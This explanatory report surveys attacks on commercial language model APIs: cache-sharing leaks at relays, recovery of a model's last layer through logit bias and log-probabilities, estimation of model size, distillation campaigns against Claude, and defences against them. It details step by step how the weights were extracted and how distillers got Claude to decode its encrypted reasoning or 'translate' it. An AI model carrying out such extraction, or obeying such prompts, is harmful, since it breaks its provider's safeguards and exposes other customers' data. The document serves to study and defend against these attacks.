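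The researchers would leave the public instructions shared and apply the namespace from the first private token, as Addagada would with vLLM's salt. They estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from real chatbot conversations, each placed after one of five public agent prompts. Compared with full sharing, the split raised the cost by 1.7% to 2.5%, and no customer reused another's private tokens. Separating the whole prompt made the same requests cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much.

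These costs are modelled using typical prices. The relay also has to identify exactly where the public text ends. If it wrongly treats a customer's own instructions as public text, it shares them with everyone. If the provider counts in blocks of 128 tokens, the split must fall at the end of a block, or the first private tokens will share a block with public ones.

No provider that Sun and colleagues measured offered API customers a namespace with a security guarantee, although a serving engine can support one, as vLLM does with its salt. A relay can instead put the code into the prompt as a text marker, since any difference in the text ends the cache match, but the model then has to read the marker too. In tests with local models, the number of correct answers fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one version of the marker and 85 with another. A trial of 48 requests to a commercial model found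 no loss caused by the marker.

### OpenAI's cache key and OpenRouter's response

OpenAI recommends separate cache keys as a protection against probing, and they are the closest thing to a namespace on its API. When Sun and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI described the key as a way to route requests and improve hit rates. It now also presents separate keys as a way to keep customers' cache accounting apart. A relay could assign each customer a different key, but the key applies to the whole request, so customers would no longer share the discount on public instructions.

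The word "accounting" may matter, because OpenAI explains in its advice on cache misses that a changed key can lead to a reported miss "without a physical cache miss". In that case, the engine may still reuse another customer's entry while the usage report shows zero. That would hide the signal that KeyPooling reads, but a faster reply might reveal the match. Timing is a much weaker signal at a relay, however. In Sun and colleagues' existing measurements, which they had not designed for this purpose, it separated hits from misses barely better than chance.

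Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey invited its staff to the repository. OpenRouter's *prompt caching* guide now explains how the relay sends an account's later requests to the same provider to get more cache hits, but not whether accounts are isolated from one another. OpenRouter sends one provider, Z.AI, a key derived from the customer's account with every request. OpenRouter describes the key as a way to improve hit rates, and nobody has published a test of whether it also separates customers.

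Customers can protect themselves without waiting for the relay, by using their own provider keys or by keeping confidential text out of the cache. Claude prompts are cached only if the request turns caching on. For OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenRouter explains how to turn caching off for a single request, which it recommends for saving money on prompts sent only once. A customer can also mark the end of the public instructions as the last point to cache. This keeps the discount on the instructions and leaves the private text out, but the customer pays the full input price for the private part of a long conversation at every turn.

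## Recovering part of an OpenAI model's weights through its API

Attacks on shared caches reveal what other customers have sent, but a customer can also use an API to learn about the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported recovering the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs, so the attack no longer works in its original, cheap form.

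### Why the scores reveal the hidden size

To choose the next token, a model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, also called a logit. The last layer computes these scores from a hidden vector $h$, a list of $d$ numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the text so far:

$$z=Wh$$

The matrix $W$ has $V$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $d$ columns. The number $d$, the model's hidden size, is usually much smaller than $V$. The first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192.

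A score vector therefore contains $V$ numbers, but only $d$ numbers determine it. All the score vectors a model can produce lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. Once an attacker has $d$ independent score vectors, every other one is a weighted sum of them.

A toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. An attacker sends it three prompts, whose hidden vectors are $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,5)$. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

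| Token | Row of $W$ | Scores $z_1$ | Scores $z_2$ | Scores $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In every row, the third score is twice the first plus the second, so $z_3=2z_1+z_2$. The third prompt adds no new dimension, nor would any further prompt, so the hidden size must be two.

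For a table with thousands of columns, the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The singular values of the toy table are about 15.1, 4.0 and 0. In a real model, rounding errors keep the values that should be zero slightly above it, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, their estimate of the hidden size was within one of the true value for five. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

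### Recovering the layer, up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition yields the layer itself. Let $Q$ be the matrix whose columns are the score vectors, and $H$ the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, so that $Q=WH$. Keeping only the $d$ large singular values gives

$$Q=U\Sigma P^{\top}\quad\Rightarrow\quad U\Sigma=QP=W(HP)=WG$$

The attacker can compute $U\Sigma$, which is the true layer multiplied by an unknown invertible $d\times d$ matrix $G$. In the toy case, the attacker could use the columns $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the layer. Token A would then have the row $(1,3)$ instead of $(1,0)$. But linear relations between the rows stay the same, so the row for C is still the sum of the rows for A and B.

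The scores alone cannot determine $G$, because

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h)=Wh$$

A model with the last layer $WG$, whose earlier layers produced $G^{-1}h$, would give exactly the same scores.

### Rebuilding the scores from log-probabilities

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the scores. OpenAI's API instead returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the scores of up to 300 tokens. Customers could use the bias to ban a word or make it more likely.

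A log-probability is the score, plus any bias, minus a constant that is the same for all tokens in that reply. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which pushes it into the top five, and compares it with a token $R$ that is there without any bias. The constant cancels:

$$(y_i-y_R)-B=z_i-z_R$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities in the reply. Suppose the toy API returns only the two most likely tokens. For the first prompt, C has the highest score, 3, and the API would not normally return D. Adding a bias of 10 to D's score puts D first, with a log-probability 7 higher than C's. Subtracting the bias from 7 gives −3, so D's original score is 3 below C's. The attacker learns only these differences between scores, but they are enough because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

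With five log-probabilities per reply, each query reveals four new scores, so getting the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding just the hidden size takes fewer queries because the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more than $d$ tokens.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
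| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. After they aligned the result with the true weights, the typical error was less than 0.001. The often-quoted estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

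### A second team's estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published their result for gpt-3.5-turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 score vectors from the model for less than $1,000, and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

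They guess that the true hidden size is 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty measurements can only add dimensions. About 500 corrupted vectors would explain why they measured a larger number. The guess is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Carlini and colleagues haven't published their confirmed figure. A further inference, that the model uses around 7 billion parameters for each token, is weaker still because it assumes that gpt-3.5-turbo has the usual proportions for a model of its width.

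Finlayson and colleagues also found that an attacker who already knows the space of possible score vectors needs only about $d$ scores from a new prompt to work out the rest. In the toy case, suppose the attacker has $z_1$ and $z_2$ and measures only the first two scores of the third prompt, 5 and 5. These fit only the combination $2z_1+z_2$, which gives the other three scores as 10, 5 and 0. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) applies this to another attack, in which a trained model reconstructs a hidden prompt from the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. That attack now needs $d+1$ log-probabilities at each step instead of $V$.

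Customers can also use the method to check whether a provider has secretly replaced a model, because the space of score vectors identifies a model almost like a fingerprint. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that providers leave the interface as it was.

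### What the attack did not recover

Neither team obtained a working model. The last layer of LLaMA-65B, for example, has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million or 0.4% of the total. The layers before it contain nonlinear steps, and the argument from weighted sums fails at the first of these. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues ask whether the attack could be extended to the whole model and answer "Probably not." A competitor who wants a model's abilities would do better to train another model on its text answers, which doesn't require scores.

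An attacker could in principle learn more about the last layer. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. If the attacker can find the ellipsoid's exact shape, the unknown matrix $G$ can only be a rotation or reflection.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated what this would require. The attacker needs about $d^2/2$ score vectors, while the original attack needs slightly more than $d$. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows with $d^6$, so doubling the hidden size multiplies it by 64.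 They succeeded with a model of 1 million parameters and a hidden size of 64. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they can't rule out a faster algorithm that could change that estimate.

### Why limiting the interface works

The attack requires precise scores for thousands of tokens, including very unlikely ones. Users who only read the answers never need these scores, so a provider can withhold them without changing the model. The attack is therefore much easier to stop than prompt injection, where harmful text arrives through the same channel as useful text.

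Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a bias still influences which token the model produces but no longer alters the log-probabilities in the reply. An attacker can still push a chosen token to the top but can no longer read its score in the reply.

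Withholding log-probabilities slows the attack but does not stop it if customers can still set a bias. The attacker raises the bias on one token until the model starts to produce it. The bias at that point equals the gap between that token's score and the top score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the original attack's 0.25.

Removing the bias option prevents this attack too, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full scores without it. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had never offered the option. OpenAI still offers it on some models in its Chat Completions API, so the slow attack may still be possible, at a cost that depends on the model's size and token rates.

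These limits make the API less useful to ordinary customers. The customer on the forum had used the bias to restrict the list of log-probabilities to a few chosen tokens, a convenient way to make a model rate fixed options. That stopped working in March 2024. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a closed model to a task by learning which tokens to promote and which to suppress, which is impossible without the bias option. Log-probabilities also give customers a cheap way to check whether their provider has changed a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that detects small changes from the log-probabilities of a single output token. Without them, a customer has to compare many whole answers to notice a change.

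Carlini and colleagues suggest some defences that would take away less from users. A provider could replace the bias with a list of banned tokens, which keeps one of its main uses. It could add noise to the scores, though this would make them somewhat less useful. It could also attach extra columns to $W$ and feed them random numbers, so that the model looks wider than it is. This barely affects the answers, and in one test it made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

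Log-probabilities can reveal other details even without a bias option. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format in which a model computes its scores. Every log-probability in a reply differs from its score by the same constant, so the researchers search for a constant that, added back to all 20 values, gives numbers that a coarse format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. This information is of little use to a competitor, but a customer could use it to notice that a provider is running a cheaper setup.

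### What text alone still reveals

If an API returns only text, an attacker can estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this method with up to 16 samples per prompt. The estimates are good enough for a statistical test of whether one model derives from another, because the test needs only a rough ranking, but they are far too coarse for recovering weights. A token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, and the attacker would need around 100 appearances to estimate its probability to within 10%.

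Text output does allow rough estimates of a model's total size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, prompted models for the next word in fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Nearly every model was trained on these texts, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić measured this relation on 19 open models of known size, then used it to set lower bounds on the sizes of other models. Testing each model took 123,000 prompts.

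In a further test on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the lower bounds all held but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For closed models, Nikolić estimates at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 111 billion for GPT-5.4. These figures don't show that Claude is larger, since a bound can be close to the true size for one model and only a ninth of it for another. The bounds aren't guaranteed either, because some rely on a test of which of two models is larger, and about one in ten of its positive results was wrong.

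For gpt-3.5-turbo, the lower bound is 9 billion parameters, above Finlayson and colleagues' guess of 7 billion. Both could be right if the model is a mixture of experts, because their guess covers only the parameters used for each token. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses obscure facts instead, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. A model can't deduce such facts, so it has to store them, and according to earlier research, models store roughly two to four bits per parameter. Li calibrated a set of 1,400 questions on 93 open models. The estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of three in each direction, so an estimate of 600 billion parameters could mean anything from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. Models that often refuse to answer look smaller than they are. A provider could deliberately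 cause a similar error in Nikolić's method by training a model not to recite famous texts.

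## The distillation campaigns against Claude

Distillation lets a competitor copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt with its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

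### How answers become training data

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. They send prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and train a weaker one, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The training reduces a loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. The teacher's log-probabilities would teach the student more per token, but the text is enough.

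Answers are more useful for training when they include the reasoning behind them. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many US developers hide these steps from customers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down, which produced a substitute for the hidden steps.

Claude can also be used to grade another model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a student model can attempt a task several times while a stronger teacher model scores each attempt. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek used Claude this way, with grading rubrics. The teacher's reply may be a single number, so this method works even if the provider hides all the reasoning.

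The three companies wanted different things. DeepSeek also collected politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. Moonshot focused on tool use, coding, data analysis and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax focused on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

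### Fewer than 700 exchanges per account

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through relays that resell it. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

The average account did little to attract attention:

$$\frac{150{,}000+3{,}400{,}000+13{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000}\approx 690\ \text{exchanges}$$

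A programmer with a coding agent can reach that number in ordinary work, because one question may lead to several requests. If a provider allows each account $c$ exchanges, a distiller who wants $N$ exchanges needs $N/c$ accounts. With a cap of 100 exchanges per account, the three companies would have needed about 165,000 accounts, seven times as many as they had, but the cap would also have shut out many paying programmers.

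The same calculation is possible for later campaigns, using figures from a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators in June and from its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot, customers' requests over 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
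| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |

The average account would have stood out only on Alibaba's busiest day. Averages can hide a few very active accounts, but a distiller can avoid having any by spreading the work evenly across accounts.

Anthropic therefore looks for what accounts have in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. In one example from Anthropic, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic saw similar prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

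### Attribution, and the companies' replies

Anthropic linked accounts to companies by comparing network addresses, payment and server details, and request metadata (the technical information sent with each prompt). It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

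Metadata that identifies a company's staff would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has published only descriptions of it. Its September report gives other investigators server addresses and app names to look up for an unrelated operation involving dating apps, but no such list for the distillers. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic on who was responsible, although they can check the arithmetic.

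Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the accused companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation. It instead quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September. Tian called distillation common practice and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", which defends distillation in general but doesn't address whether Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

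### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Washington

Other developers described similar activity. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in an account quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and hid their access behind third-party routers. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, but did not name the company behind it.

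On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, describes coordinated campaigns that use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The memorandum attributes the campaigns mainly to entities in China. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), it commits the government to promote information sharing among developers, help them detect extraction and work with them to hold those responsible accountable.

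These commitments carry no penalty. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would go further by creating a public list of offenders and authorizing sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the research institute IAPS, also calls for specific accountability mechanisms and measures to address distillers' access to advanced chips.

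In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

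Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later in 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the lists with caution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

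### Seven companies by September

ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, called Alibaba's campaign the largest known attack of this kind on the company. By September the count had grown from 28.8 million exchanges to more than 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the numbers should not be added together.

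| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Made Claude write its reasoning between text tags |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Passed on requests from users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Used Claude to clean captured reasoning |
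| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Sent its customers' saved sessions to Claude |

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from relays and apps that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company and offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that collects answers this way doesn't need to write prompts, because customers supply real tasks and pay for the answers.

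Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes answered their own customers with Claude's output. A customer who had chosen Moonshot's Kimi model could get an answer from Claude without knowing that the prompt had gone to a foreign company. One engineer exposed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies this way. Some of this traffic served customers as well as training, and Moonshot is known to have saved only part of it, so the number of exchanges is higher than the number that became training data.

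### How much a student learns

Early research suggested that a competitor gained little by copying a model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style better than its knowledge. Human raters liked the results, but in tests the models closed little of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered.

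The campaigns against Claude involved far more text than Gudibande and colleagues used. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in February's disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least a thousand times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model, and CNAS concludes that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger by orders of magnitude.

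A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 dataset, but the companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset, while MiniMax's come to 120 billion or more. The February figures are therefore much stronger evidence of a large effect on MiniMax's models than on DeepSeek's.

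More recent experiments show that student models can learn to do a task, not just talk about it. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained small models on the recorded actions of stronger agents and left the space for reasoning empty. A second term in the training objective kept each student close to its original behaviour. With reasoning turned back on, the students reasoned in their own way but acted like their teachers.

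They tested the students on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on the actions of an open teacher model with 27 billion parameters raised its success rate from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. With a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the summaries its API provides, the rate reached 48%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, training with the same closed teacher raised the success rate from 3% to 28%.

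The older and newer results are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation did poorly on tasks that weren't in the training data, while Kopiczko and colleagues trained a student on agents' work and tested it on the same kind of work. A company that wants a good coding agent can collect coding sessions, as MiniMax did. Kopiczko and colleagues' student still failed more than half of the AppWorld tasks, so the study doesn't show that a copy can match its teacher.

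Access to the full reasoning helps further. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the second solved 71.8%. The second failed about 44% more often but was still capable at programming. Without its score before training, it is impossible to tell how much of that ability came from Claude.

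That uncertainty applies to the Chinese models as well. To measure the gain directly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to US models in coding than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because their developers copied coding skills or because they worked harder on coding. NSTM-4 acknowledges that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

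### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

In the campaigns Anthropic reported, the companies sent prompts through the API and received answers, often using accounts opened with false names or stolen cards. This did not require breaking into American networks, although the Washington Examiner article describes foreign entities doing so and its headline uses the word "espionage".

Those false names and cards may matter more in US law than the distillation. CNAS considers it likely that some of the relays' activity is criminal, because using fraudulent credentials can amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access. The same laws would apply to someone who used a stolen API key for any other purpose. They do little to settle whether a company may train a model on answers it obtained honestly.

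Anthropic's terms forbid that training, and in February the company accused the companies of breaching both the terms and its regional restrictions. A contract claim is harder to bring against a company that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime is said to have done, because the buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction that benefits a foreign adversary, so an American company that did the same would fall outside the definition. This may be reasonable in a paper about national security, but the definition can't be used to decide whether the practice itself is wrong. Anthropic's definition covers any covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, whoever benefits.

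Critics also see a double standard, since AI developers trained their models on other people's writing, usually without asking, and now object when others train on their models' output. One answer is that the distillers broke an agreement and used fraud to get past a ban, while many authors had put their work on public websites. But those authors hadn't agreed to the training either, and the distillers at least often paid for what they took. Someone who accepts training on text without permission can still condemn the use of stolen cards, but will find it harder to explain why the training is wrong when the text comes from a model.

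Anthropic's main argument is that distillation creates a risk for the public, regardless of who owns the answers. It reports that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even from exchanges that contain little about them, and that the teacher's safeguards do not transfer. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping copies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China.

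### Hiding and locking the reasoning

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to API customers as an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these blocks, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign.

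In response, Anthropic now checks that each reasoning block comes back with exactly the messages, tools and instructions that produced it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this also affects many legitimate programs, which shorten old messages or change tools during a conversation. These programs now get an error unless the developer adapts them or lets the API drop the reasoning. Dropping it can make the model use many more tokens. On several models, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, so older accounts are more useful to distillers, who can get access to them by stealing API keys. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers all accounts.

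OpenAI has taken similar steps, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal test, attacks on hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Anyone who lets an agent change files or databases loses a useful check when the reasoning is hidden.

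Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. To make repeated extraction attempts expensive, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that customers can therefore be charged for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

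Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that, on early evidence, distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% less data. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. The figure doesn't cover student models that learn from visible actions or from grades. Distillers can also move to a less protected model. When Zhipu struggled to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, it turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to a rival US company's model.

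### Identity checks, altered answers and watermarks

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity if their account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, which the distillers often exploited. Legitimate applicants face these extra checks too. A company that collects transcripts from a relay's real customers may still pass all of the checks.

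The three US agencies advise providers to subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer mistaken for a distiller may then rely on a deliberately worse answer without knowing it, whereas a customer blocked by mistake sees an error and can complain. The advisory also warns that distillers test answers for such changes.

A watermark would instead help to prove copying afterwards. The provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly prefer one half. A student trained on enough of this text may learn the preference. Suppose an unrelated model chooses the preferred half 50% of the time and the student 51%. If the choices are independent, the difference over $N$ tokens, measured in standard deviations, is

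$$z=\frac{0.51-0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/N}}=0.02\sqrt{N}$$

With 100,000 tokens this gives 6.3, which is far too high to be due to chance. A distiller can weaken the signal by having another model rewrite the answers. Proof of distillation would not by itself make a company abroad withdraw its model. Anthropic did not list watermarks among its defences in February or September.

### Sharing signals without sharing prompts

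A distiller can spread its requests across several providers, so each sees only part of the campaign. Relays can hide who sent a request and from where, but the prompt still has to reach the model. Providers could compare prompts, and CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes instead of the text. Distillers vary their prompts, and an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so providers would need a hash that gives similar results for similar texts.

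Such matches would also catch innocent users. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes common methods of extracting reasoning and notes that each can also have harmless uses. A teacher may ask a model to explain each step, and a company may send the same template thousands of times. If providers share signals, several could ban the same innocent customer at once.

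US companies are also unsure how much they may share under competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can disclose about their customers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange account details, network origins and hashed prompts. Contracts are another obstacle. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon promises not to show the prompts and answers to Anthropic. A hospital may choose the service for that reason, but the promise also keeps Anthropic from seeing a distiller's requests.

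## Extracting books from production language models

A company that distils Claude can use almost any answers that show the abilities it wants to copy. In memorisation extraction, the attacker wants specific text that the model saw in training. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that text an API customer could get in *Extracting books from production language models*. They got Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for about $120.

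### From an opening sentence to a whole book

The researchers tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. They mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily, so the results don't describe books in general.

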